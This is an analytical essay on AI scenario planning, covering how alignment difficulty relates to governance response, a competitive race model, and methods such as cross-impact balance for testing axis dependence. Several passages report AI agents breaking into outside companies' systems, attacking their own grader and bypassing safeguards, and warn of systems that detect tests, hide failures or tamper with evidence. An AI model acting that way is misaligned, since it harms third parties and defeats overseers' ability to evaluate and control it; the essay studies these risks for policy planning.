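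These axes look more independent than the earlier pairs. The difficulty of alignment is largely a fact about the technology, which no parliament can change by voting. But governance is a reaction, and politicians and executives can react only to what they see. They can't observe the difficulty of alignment directly. They can observe AI systems doing things that nobody wanted, so the link between the axes runs through visible failures:

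alignment difficulty → visible failures → governance response

Either step can break down. Alignment may be hard without producing failures that anyone notices, and people who notice failures may do little about them.

### How the response affects the problem

The governance response also affects how difficult alignment is. A strong response can give researchers more time and money for safety work, so they may solve in five years a problem they couldn't have solved in one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thinks the risk of disaster depends heavily on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He rejects the idea that the probability is fixed, as in a roll of the dice.

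In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. The builder can resolve part of the disagreement by separating risk from difficulty. Care reduces the risk, but how much care is enough depends on the difficulty, so the axis should measure difficulty.

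Competition can affect both axes of the matrix. When CFG chose the uncertainties for its scenarios, it reasoned that if one developer led its competitors by at least a year, that developer would have more time to work on alignment and governments would find it easier to intervene. CFG also thought an arms race between the United States and China could lead developers to cut corners on safety. A close race could therefore leave alignment unsolved and governance weak, even if visible failures had no effect on politics.

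### A worked example

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose failures become visible with a probability of 0.7 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy. A strong response follows with a probability of 0.6 after visible failures and 0.1 otherwise. The chance of a strong response is then:

- if alignment is hard, 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45
- if alignment is easy, 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

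A strong governance response is more than twice as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. But if hard and easy alignment are equally likely, the correlation (phi) between difficulty and response is only 0.27, and the effective number of cells is still 3.6 out of 4. The correlation is weak because it is the product of two moderate ones, 0.50 between difficulty and visible failures and 0.53 between visible failures and a strong response.

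The table shows how the result changes if one probability in the example is different.

| Change to the example | Strong response if hard | Strong response if easy | Phi | Probability of "hard alignment, weak response" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 20% | 0.27 | 27.5% |
| Hard alignment rarely produces visible failures (0.2 instead of 0.7) | 20% | 20% | 0 | 40% |
| Competition halves the chance of a strong response to failures (0.3 instead of 0.6) | 24% | 14% | 0.13 | 38% |
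| Faulty tests cause visible failures even if alignment is easy (0.6 instead of 0.2) | 45% | 40% | 0.05 | 27.5% |

In the second row, the axes are no longer linked, even though alignment is as hard as before and people respond to failures just as readily. This could happen if a system whose goals differ from its developers' intentions behaves well whenever it detects a test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. It also says that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts should consider whether the systems have tampered with the evidence.

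The link between alignment difficulty and a strong governance response could even become negative. The systems hardest to align might also be the best at concealing their failures. If the probability of visible failures were therefore only 10% when alignment was hard, a strong response would have a 15% chance in that case, compared with 20% if alignment was easy.

In every row, "hard alignment, weak response" has a probability above 25%. This may be the cell where planning matters most, because it contains the futures with the greatest danger and the fewest people working to reduce it. A builder who assumes that a serious problem must eventually provoke a serious response would delete the cell.

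The result also depends on how the builder words the technical axis. Suppose the axis is whether researchers have solved alignment by the final year. If alignment is easy, they succeed 95% of the time with a strong response and 80% with a weak one. If it is hard, they succeed 40% of the time with a strong response and 10% with a weak one. A strong response helps in both cases, but the two axes seem almost unrelated. With the probabilities from the first row, researchers solve alignment in 57% of the futures with a strong response and 51% of those with a weak one. The gap is small because strong responses occur mostly when alignment is hard. A builder who saw only the 57% and 51% might wrongly conclude that governance hardly matters.

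### Whether warnings lead to action

People who expect a strong link believe that governments need a shock before they will act. In an analysis of its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations suggests that meaningful international cooperation may become feasible only after incidents serious enough to force political leaders to act. It attributes this to a lack of trust between the major powers and the difficulty of verifying what happens inside a data centre. Even if such incidents are necessary for cooperation, they could still be insufficient.

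Anthropic built its safety policy partly on the hope that warnings would lead to action. The first version, from September 2023, set capability thresholds and required stricter safeguards once a model crossed them. When Anthropic replaced the policy in February, it explained that it had planned to use the evidence from each threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act too (Anthropic, 2026). It had also hoped that the world would see the dangers clearly by the time models reached the higher thresholds.

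Anthropic found that the thresholds did little to create agreement, because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. A government that wanted to wait could easily cite evidence like this as a reason.

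Anthropic also reported that governments had acted slowly on AI safety during three years of rapid progress, and that stronger capabilities had not by themselves prompted them to act. The company was explaining why it had relaxed its own commitments, so it had some interest in blaming the political climate. Its account describes capability tests rather than failures, and a model that passes a biology exam gives politicians much less to react to than one that breaks into a company.

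Even a warning that everyone accepts can come too late for legislation. The Centre for Future Generations points out that the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass. If a legislature needed that long after the first visible failure, a two-year takeoff would be over before the law passed.

### A model of competing developers

Competition might weaken the response at the moment when it is most needed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple mathematical model of how this could happen. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these assumptions:

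- The model gives each team a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, because precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI is successful with a probability of s, and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

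The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains seε/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway and now runs more risk when it does, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

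s = μ/(en)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. If μ is 2 and enmity is 1, two teams are completely safe, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and have a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for the same values of μ and enmity.

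| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The main result is that more teams, more enmity and more information can all increase the danger. Information can do so because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions, and a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. With five teams that know nobody's capability, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Extra teams make a disaster less likely when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble.

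The model has no parameter for the difficulty of alignment, but μ can represent part of it. If harder alignment meant that full precautions slowed a team down twice as much, the effect would be the same as halving μ. Five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, would then cut their safety level from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 80%. Developers would take the fewest precautions when alignment was hardest, which is the opposite of the effect that visible failures would have.

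The model makes the strong assumption that complete precautions remove all risk, so any sufficiently careful team can solve alignment. Another strong assumption is that the first AI decides everything, which makes winning worth far more than it would be if several companies could share the market. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, one participant argued that teams might need some safety just to build systems that work in the real world. The discussion also includes a proposal to add a government regulator, which the model lacks. A regulator that could enforce a minimum safety level would remove the incentive to undercut it, so the model describes what happens when state governance is already weak.

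Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but this would push the world towards concentration. OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A scenario builder who accepts both arguments should expect dispersed capability to carry more risk of disaster but less risk of domination by one developer.

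### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause fits the race model fairly well. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

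Anthropic's policy describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's blunter explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

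*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This defends the company's honesty, but it also means the pledge was weakest in a race, when it would have mattered most. In the LessWrong comments on the post, a supporter of such policies argued that they had depended heavily on becoming regulation, which by then seemed extremely unlikely.

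### The agent incidents of 2026

Within months, failures became much more visible, as several leading developers disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into outside organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its systems had broken into three organisations, and Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. In September, Google reported that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies in May.

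Whether the failures became visible depended partly on who was looking for them. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, and Google disclosed its own only after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. Without that review and inquiry, both companies might have had the same failures with no public warning.

These incidents could mean that alignment is hard, or that the companies ran their tests badly. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that let its model reach the internet during a cybersecurity test. If developers ask a model to attack a practice target and accidentally connect it to real ones, its attack on a real company may show only that it followed instructions. Isolating test networks properly would prevent such attacks without any progress on alignment.

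The Hugging Face incident is harder to explain this way. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that, without being asked to, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei regards this as misalignment, and warns that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused catastrophic damage. He leads one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents had happened at his own company. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September an internal OpenAI model also bypassed security safeguards to gain unauthorised internet access. A badly configured network may have made that easier, but it doesn't explain why the model bypassed a safeguard.

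The incidents should change a builder's mind less if they would also be common when alignment is easy. In the worked example, seeing a failure raises the probability of hard alignment from 50% to 78%. If hurried testing instead made the chance of a visible failure 90% when alignment is hard and 70% when it is easy, seeing one would raise the probability only to 56%.

The incidents also involved current systems, whereas the axis is about much more advanced ones. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Both wrote after the incidents, so agreeing that something went wrong in the summer did not settle how hard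 alignment is. The incidents are good evidence that present methods fail in some conditions, but much weaker evidence about how long researchers would need to fix them.

### How strong the response was

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, the day Amodei called for slower progress. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after the unauthorised internet access. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI acknowledged a competitive disadvantage from the pause.

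On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The company would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees. Anthropic continued smaller research projects and said it would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

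These steps were real but small. At the pace Epoch measured, six weeks of progress amounts to less than two points on its index, well within the uncertainty of a single model's score. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Lifland would prefer companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

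The delay is also hard to check from outside. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company kept releasing products throughout the autumn. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before its shares went on sale. The post accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Independent evaluators could provide a better check. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, but the company still decides when its safety work is good enough.

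The federal government's response was weaker still. September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence supported industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, but it was voluntary. Lotz reported at the end of November that the states had led AI regulation so far, while politicians in Washington debated whether federal law should override state law. Amodei was still only proposing principles for a federal law that would make testing mandatory and let authorities stop dangerous training.

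California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act predate the July disclosures, so they are not evidence that the incidents prompted governments to act. Anthropic's February announcement had already cited both as examples of governments starting to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. In the example, they fall under the case where some response occurs without visible failures. They also show that developers' voluntary policies can influence legislation, even when a company later weakens its own.

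People who expected warnings to produce action can point to Anthropic. In February, because of competition, it dropped a pledge to pause, but by November it had delayed a training run even though competition was still intense. In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, and only one of them, the Hugging Face incident, was a visible failure. The other was AI's growing ability to build its successors. He also said that no security incident had prompted the November delay. The incidents probably contributed to his change of mind, but nobody can say whether he would have reached the same view without them.

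The 2026 response counts as strong if "strong" means that leading developers accept some commercial cost, but clearly not if it means a binding agreement like the one in CFG's scenarios, which would restrict AI development in at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China. A builder who mixes the two definitions will put the same year in different cells. Developer restraint and binding law should be defined separately, because companies acted within weeks while Congress had passed no comparable law by early December.

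A government that plans for "hard alignment, weak response" shouldn't count on a crisis to create political will. It could require developers to report serious failures, and it could prepare legal powers before it needs them. In the worked example, raising the chance that hard alignment produces visible failures from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the chance of a strong response from 45% to 55%. Raising only the chance that visible failures lead to a strong response, from 0.6 to 0.8, increases the chance of a strong response from 45% to 59%. Making both changes increases it to 73%.

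## Testing axes for dependence

Twelve candidate axes form 66 pairs, and few teams have time to argue through every pair premise by premise, but there are quicker tests. Writing histories and checking pairs of end states can reveal combinations that cannot happen. Conditional probabilities measure how strongly two axes are linked, and cross-impact balance identifies which combinations are consistent when several influences act at once.

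### Writing a history for every corner

The cheapest test is to write a short causal history for each of the four cells:

1. Choose the final year, and define each end state clearly enough that a reader could tell whether it had happened.
2. Starting from the present, list five or six events that lead to the cell, with a date and a cause for each.
3. Ask someone who did not write the history to attack its weakest step.
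4. Count the special assumptions that each cell needs.

An invented history for "fast and dispersed" might begin in 2027, when four companies have models of similar strength. In 2028, AI systems take over most of the research at all four companies, which own similar numbers of chips. In 2029, one company starts to pull away, but a foreign government steals that company's newest model and gives it to its own developers. By 2031, AI is far more capable, and several developers still have comparable systems.

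Both cells need special assumptions. One needs an even supply of chips and a well-timed theft, which a critic would probably attack. "Fast and concentrated" needs a leader that keeps its discoveries secret and owns more chips than its rivals. Neither cell is obviously harder to reach, so both stay. If everyone who tried to write a history for one cell needed the same special assumption, such as a theft, the axes would probably be linked, and the builder would know what could break the link.

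A small team can draft four histories like this in an afternoon. However, the test can't detect a strong correlation that leaves every cell possible. Adding events also makes a story more vivid but less probable. If each of five events has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is about 33%.

The test can also be too strict, because the writers may fail to think of a path. The Centre for Future Generations, for instance, added its ending with many dispersed developers only late in its project.

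### Checking every pair of end states

Morphological analysis explores a complicated problem by listing the factors involved, giving each one several possible states and studying the combinations. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, explains how its users remove the combinations that make no sense:

1. For each pair of factors, they ask whether one directly constrains the other. If not, they skip the pair.
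2. For each pair of states in the remaining pairs, they ask whether the two can coexist. They mark the states as a good fit, possible but far-fetched, or impossible together.
3. They write down the reason for any judgement that isn't obvious, because clients will ask for it. They should also be able to give an example of any pair they have called possible.
4. They delete every combination that contains an impossible pair.

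A study of Sweden's bomb shelter programme in the 1990s included the options of building shelters only in the largest cities and giving everyone the same quality of shelter. These options contradict each other, so every combination containing both had to be removed. Ruling out a few such pairs can quickly shrink a large set. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, says that checking pairs for contradictions can remove 90% or even 99% of the combinations in a typical model. Models of the long-term future often keep many more, because people can rule out little with confidence.

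With N factors that have v states each, the check needs at most ½N(N − 1) × v² comparisons.

| Factors | States per factor | Comparisons | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 60 | 64 |
| 10 | 2 | 180 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 4 | 448 | 65,536 |

For a single two-by-two matrix, checking pairs is the same as checking cells. Checking pairs saves work only when there are about six or more two-state factors. At two minutes per comparison, the 448 comparisons in the last row would take about 15 hours. Ritchey also insists on an outside facilitator with no stake in the problem, which makes the method more demanding.

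When both factors run along a scale, he finds that the impossible pairs tend to cluster in two opposite corners of the grid, leaving a band of workable pairs along the other diagonal. In his model of Swedish rescue services, a full plan for chemical accidents was incompatible with only basic training, while the middle levels of planning and training fitted together more easily. A two-by-two matrix uses only the extremes of each axis, so it can have two empty corners even when the axes are compatible over most of their range.

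Ritchey distinguishes combinations that are logically contradictory or practically impossible from those that people find unacceptable. Only contradiction and impossibility should count against a cell. A team that finds "hard alignment, weak response" unacceptable has a reason to plan for it.

He also warns against marking a link between two factors as direct when it runs through a third. Suppose a team's list of factors includes automated AI research, and the team believes that fast progress leads to concentration only through that factor. If the team marks "fast" and "dispersed" as impossible together, it also rules out futures in which progress is fast for another reason, such as a sudden abundance of chips.

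Checking states in pairs can miss a contradiction among three of them. A scenario might have ten frontier developers, training runs that cost $100 billion each, and total AI spending of $200 billion. Any two of these can coexist. Ten developers could each pay for a $100 billion run if total spending were higher, or share $200 billion if runs cost less, and a single developer could pay for a $100 billion run out of the $200 billion. But all three can't hold together, because one run per developer would cost $1 trillion.

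The check also doesn't measure how likely a combination is. If fast progress made concentration 95% likely, "fast and dispersed" would still pass. Ritchey would not see dependent factors as a fault anyway, because he argues that contradictions between factors are often what a policy study needs to find, and that modellers who insist on independent factors defeat the study's purpose. That is reasonable for a model with eight factors and thousands of combinations, but a matrix with only four cells is much less useful if it loses two of them.

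### Asking experts for conditional probabilities

To measure a link that leaves every cell possible, a builder can ask experts for the probability of one end state under each state of the other axis. For speed and concentration, the questions are:

1. What is the chance that progress will be fast?
2. Suppose you learn that progress was fast. What is the chance that capability is concentrated in the final year?
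3. Suppose you learn that progress was slow. What is the chance then?

The further apart an expert's probabilities for "concentrated" are under "fast" and under "slow", the stronger the link between the axes. Suppose an expert gives "fast" a 40% chance, and "concentrated" a 70% chance if "fast" and a 45% chance if "slow". Multiplying gives probabilities of 28% for "fast and concentrated", 12% for "fast and dispersed", 27% for "slow and concentrated" and 33% for "slow and dispersed". No cell is empty, and the correlation (phi) is 0.25, so this expert sees a modest link.

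A facilitator can check these answers by asking the expert beforehand for the overall chance of concentration. That chance has to lie between the two conditional answers, and here it should be 55% (28% plus 27%). An expert who had said 75% would have to change at least one answer.

Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, ask instead how many times more likely one event becomes when another is known to occur:

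multiplier = P(A if B) / P(A)

In the example, fast progress makes concentration about 1.27 times as likely (70/55). Roponen and Salo prefer this form because some evidence suggests that people are better at judging relative sizes than at giving numbers. But an expert who gives concentration a 55% chance and says fast progress would double it has implied a probability of 110%. The multiplier is also the same in both directions, so learning that capability is concentrated must raise the chance of fast progress by the same factor, from 40% to 51%. Asking the question both ways is therefore another useful check.

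Conditional questions also show whether a correlation comes from differences between the experts rather than a link between the events. An expert who sees no link will give the same probability of concentration whether progress is fast or slow. The builder should calculate the difference between these two probabilities for each expert before averaging, because averages can show a link that no expert believes in.

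The idea of asking how one event changes the odds of another began with a game that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company in the 1960s. Each card described an uncertain event and gave its probability. Players rolled a die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the probabilities of other events changed.

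This test takes very little effort for two axes, because each expert gives only three numbers. Ten two-state factors need 55, one for each factor and one for each pair, and even these don't determine the probability of a combination of three or more states. Roponen and Salo calculate probabilities for whole combinations from the experts' answers, even when some of the answers conflict. They used the method to study how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces.

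They acknowledge that no expert can easily give many estimates that fully obey the laws of probability. Estimates that obey those laws can still be inaccurate. An expert may also hear "if progress is fast" as "if somebody speeds progress up", which changes the question. Asking "suppose you learn that progress is fast" makes this mistake less likely.

### How cross-impact balance works

Cross-impact balance (CIB) replaces probabilities with scores. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed it in 2001 and published a detailed account in 2006. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out the procedure:

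1. Choose the factors and the possible states of each.
2. Score how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of every other factor, usually from −3 to +3. Count only direct influences.
3. Take one combination and add up the scores that its states give to every state of each factor.
4. Call the combination consistent if no factor has an alternative state with a higher total than the chosen one.
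5. Repeat this for every combination.

In symbols, let C_ij(k, l) be the score that state k of factor i gives to state l of factor j. A combination z is consistent if, for every factor j and every state l,

Σ_i C_ij(z_i, z_j) ≥ Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l)

The scores can come from published research, consultations with experts or the analysts' own estimates, according to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*.

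Weimer-Jehle demonstrates CIB with five acquaintances who each agree, disagree or have no opinion on a public question. Only two of the 243 possible combinations of opinions are consistent. In both, two of the acquaintances, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion, though neither directly influences the other. CIB can therefore reveal links that run through other factors, which a team looking at one pair at a time could easily miss.

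### An example with pace, concentration and openness

The following scores are illustrative. The example takes the pace of progress as given, so nothing influences it. Each score towards "concentrated" counts with the opposite sign towards "dispersed", and likewise for "closed" and "open".

| Influence | Score towards "concentrated" | Score towards "closed" |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | +2 | +1 |
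| Slow progress | −1 | −1 |
| Closed models | +1 | – |
| Open models | −2 | – |
| Concentrated capability | – | +2 |
| Dispersed capability | – | −1 |

For fast progress, dispersed capability and closed models, the total towards "concentrated" is 2 + 1, or +3, so the total towards "dispersed" is −3. The combination contains "dispersed", the lower-scoring state, so it is inconsistent. Doing the same for all eight combinations gives these results.

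| Combination | Total towards "concentrated" | Total towards "closed" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, concentrated, closed | +3 | +3 | Consistent |
| Fast, concentrated, open | 0 | +3 | Inconsistent |
| Fast, dispersed, closed | +3 | 0 | Inconsistent |
| Fast, dispersed, open | 0 | 0 | Consistent, with two ties |
| Slow, concentrated, closed | 0 | +1 | Consistent, with one tie |
| Slow, concentrated, open | −3 | +1 | Inconsistent |
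| Slow, dispersed, closed | 0 | −2 | Inconsistent |
| Slow, dispersed, open | −3 | −2 | Consistent |

Four combinations survive. A matrix of pace and concentration keeps all four cells, because each contains one surviving combination. A matrix of openness and concentration keeps only two, "closed and concentrated" and "open and dispersed". On these scores, a builder should choose the first matrix.

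CIB can also show where an inconsistent combination would lead. The analyst switches each badly fitting state to the one with the highest total, recalculates, and continues until nothing changes or the combinations start to repeat. Weimer-Jehle describes several rules for the order of the switches. The possible consistent end points are the same under every rule, but different rules can lead from the same starting point to different end points.

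The combination of slow progress, concentrated capability and open models illustrates this. Neither concentration nor openness fits the rest of the combination. If both switch at once, the process ends at "slow, dispersed, open", but if openness switches first, it ends at "slow, concentrated, closed". The second route may be more realistic, since a company can stop publishing its models in a day, while building a new rival takes years.

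### How small changes in the scores affect the result

Two of the four remaining combinations depend on ties. Weimer-Jehle calls such combinations marginally consistent, and a small change in a score can rule them out. If fast progress favours concentration by +3 instead of +2, "fast, dispersed, open" has a total of +1 towards "concentrated" and is ruled out. Every remaining fast future is then concentrated, which leaves the "fast, dispersed" cell of the matrix of pace and concentration empty.

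Few experts could defend the difference between +2 and +3. The scores have no natural unit, and Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying every score that affects one factor by the same positive number leaves the results unchanged, so only their relative sizes matter. Here +2 for fast progress cancels −2 for open models, while +3 outweighs it. The builder therefore has to judge which of two opposing influences is stronger, and that is much harder than judging their directions.

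Symmetrical scoring can also distort the result. A builder may give slow progress −2 just because fast progress got +2, and do the same throughout the table. Weimer-Jehle proves that whenever a combination is consistent in such a table, its exact opposite is consistent too. The builder may therefore find pairs of opposite scenarios because of the scoring rather than anything known about AI.

A more serious problem with the example is that "fast, dispersed, closed" fails even though it resembles the world of 2026, when several companies had closely matched closed models. Its total towards "dispersed" is six points below its total towards "concentrated", the widest gap in the table.

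One defence is that CIB is meant to find combinations that sustain themselves, and the world can pass through others on the way to them. Under the switching rules, "fast, dispersed, closed" turns into "fast, concentrated, closed", so the scores imply that one or a few of the companies will soon pull far ahead. That could happen, especially if AI takes over AI research, but the builder would need evidence for this forecast beyond the scores.

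Changing a score is at least as reasonable. Faster progress has so far coincided with shorter leads, so a builder could give fast progress −1 towards "concentrated" instead of +2. "Fast, dispersed, closed" is then consistent because of two ties, there are five consistent combinations, and three cells of the matrix of openness and concentration remain possible instead of two. A builder should always check that the present world is consistent under the scores and, if it isn't, either change them or explain why the present can't last.

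CIB can rule out a combination that is merely less likely than others. A net score of +1 towards "concentrated" excludes "dispersed" just as completely as a net score of +6. In a probabilistic analysis, a moderate link between openness and the number of developers leaves all four cells with probabilities well above zero. When a combination fails a CIB analysis, the scored influences weigh against it, but the builder still has to decide whether it could happen.

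### Comparison with pairwise checks and Bayesian networks

CIB adds direction and strength to the pairwise check. In morphological analysis, a team asks only whether two states can coexist, so one answer covers both directions. In CIB, concentration can favour closed models more strongly than closed models favour concentration. CIB also sums influences, so several weak pressures can rule out a combination even if each pair in it is possible.

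This makes CIB more informative but also easier to get wrong. Someone checking whether "dispersed" and "closed" can occur together could cite 2026 as an example and mark the pair as possible, but the CIB table excludes it at either pace. CIB also needs up to twice as many judgements, because it scores each direction of influence separately. Ten two-state factors require up to 360 scores, or 180 if the score for one state is always the score for the other with the sign reversed.

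A Bayesian network is a diagram of arrows between factors, with probabilities for each factor's states given the states of the factors that point to it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of every combination. If pace influences concentration, and both influence openness, the network needs seven probabilities: one for pace, two for concentration and four for openness. Estimating them takes about as much work as the eight scores in the CIB example, and the result could show "fast, dispersed, closed" as unlikely instead of deleting it.

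However, the arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop. In the CIB example, concentration affects openness and openness affects concentration, so someone building a network would have to drop one influence or model several points in time. CIB handles the loop directly and doesn't require probabilities, which suits planners who distrust them, but it can't show which surviving combination is more likely. As Roponen and Salo point out, methods without probabilities can't be used in probabilistic risk analysis or calculations of expected benefit.

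For a single pair of axes, conditional probabilities are usually the better choice because they take minutes to estimate and measure the dependence directly. Cross-impact balance (CIB) is worth the extra work when the axes come from a longer list of factors that influence each other in loops.

### How far to trust the scores

Because a one-point change in a score can delete a scenario, it matters how far experts disagree. This is hard to find out from finished projects, because expert panels often record only the score they agreed on and, as *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* notes, rarely document dissent. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) lists this among the method's limitations: "CIB Does Not Study Reality but Mental Models of Reality".

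Averaging can hide disagreement that changes the result. Suppose three experts score the effect of fast progress on concentration at +1, +2 and +3, and agree on everything else. The average is +2, which keeps the combination "fast, dispersed, open". If the builder analyses each expert's table separately, the combination passes in two tables and fails in the third, which shows that it depends on a disputed judgement.

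A builder can also add small random errors to the scores and count how often each combination survives. If errors are equally likely in either direction, a tie breaks the wrong way half the time. "Slow, concentrated, closed" has one tie, so it survives in about half the trials. "Fast, dispersed, open" has two ties, so it survives in about a quarter of the trials, however small the errors are. The two combinations without ties almost always survive small errors.

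*AI-Simulated Expert Panels* (2026) applies this kind of test on a much larger scale, with scores from a language model instead of people. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview play five experts on Germany's energy transition to 2050, in fields such as policy, technology and public behaviour. They told the simulated experts to challenge each other before agreeing on each score. The panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which allow about 14 million combinations and need up to 1,890 scores.

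The panel also rated its confidence in every score on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers turned these ratings into random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points at the highest confidence and 1.5 at the lowest, and made the errors larger for later years. They then ran 10,000 simulations in five-year steps, with further random shocks. By 2050, the share of simulations in which Germany was on course for net-zero emissions had grown. Other simulated panels chose one path and turned it into numbers for energy models.

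The researchers say the method can produce a new set of scenarios in days rather than months. They also kept more than 250,000 words of the simulated discussions, a record human panels seldom match, so a reader can look up the reason for a score.

But the study, which has not been peer reviewed, gives little evidence that the scores are right. It reports no comparison with scores from human experts. One model played all five experts, so their agreement is closer to one opinion than to five. The same model supplied the confidence ratings, and if those were too high, the random errors were too small. The 10,000 simulations show how much the results vary given those ratings, and running more would not correct a mistaken score. The researchers suggest using different models for different experts. This would help somewhat, but models trained on much the same text may share mistakes.

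They also warn that a consistent combination may still not make a coherent story, and note that people can review or override any score. For a builder with little money, a sensible compromise is to have a language model draft the table, find the scores that decide which combinations survive, and ask human experts about only those. In the three-factor example, an expert with ten minutes should use them to judge whether fast progress concentrates capability more than open models disperse it.

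## Dependence in published AI scenario sets

Two teams that built AI scenarios for policymakers have published enough detail to show which links they assumed between their axes. One worked for the British government, which released a set in 2025 and a revised one in 2026. The other is the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). Both listed more than two uncertainties and used a version of the pairwise consistency check to remove combinations.

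### The first British set

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as preparation for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The office consulted more than 70 experts and grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five axes: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Two extreme states for each axis gave 32 combinations.

The team then tested every end state against every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left only 13. Experts voted on these to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting, and the office scored each of the five from 1 to 5 on every axis. A 5 means fully open access on the access axis and the safest systems on the safety axis.

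| 2023 scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
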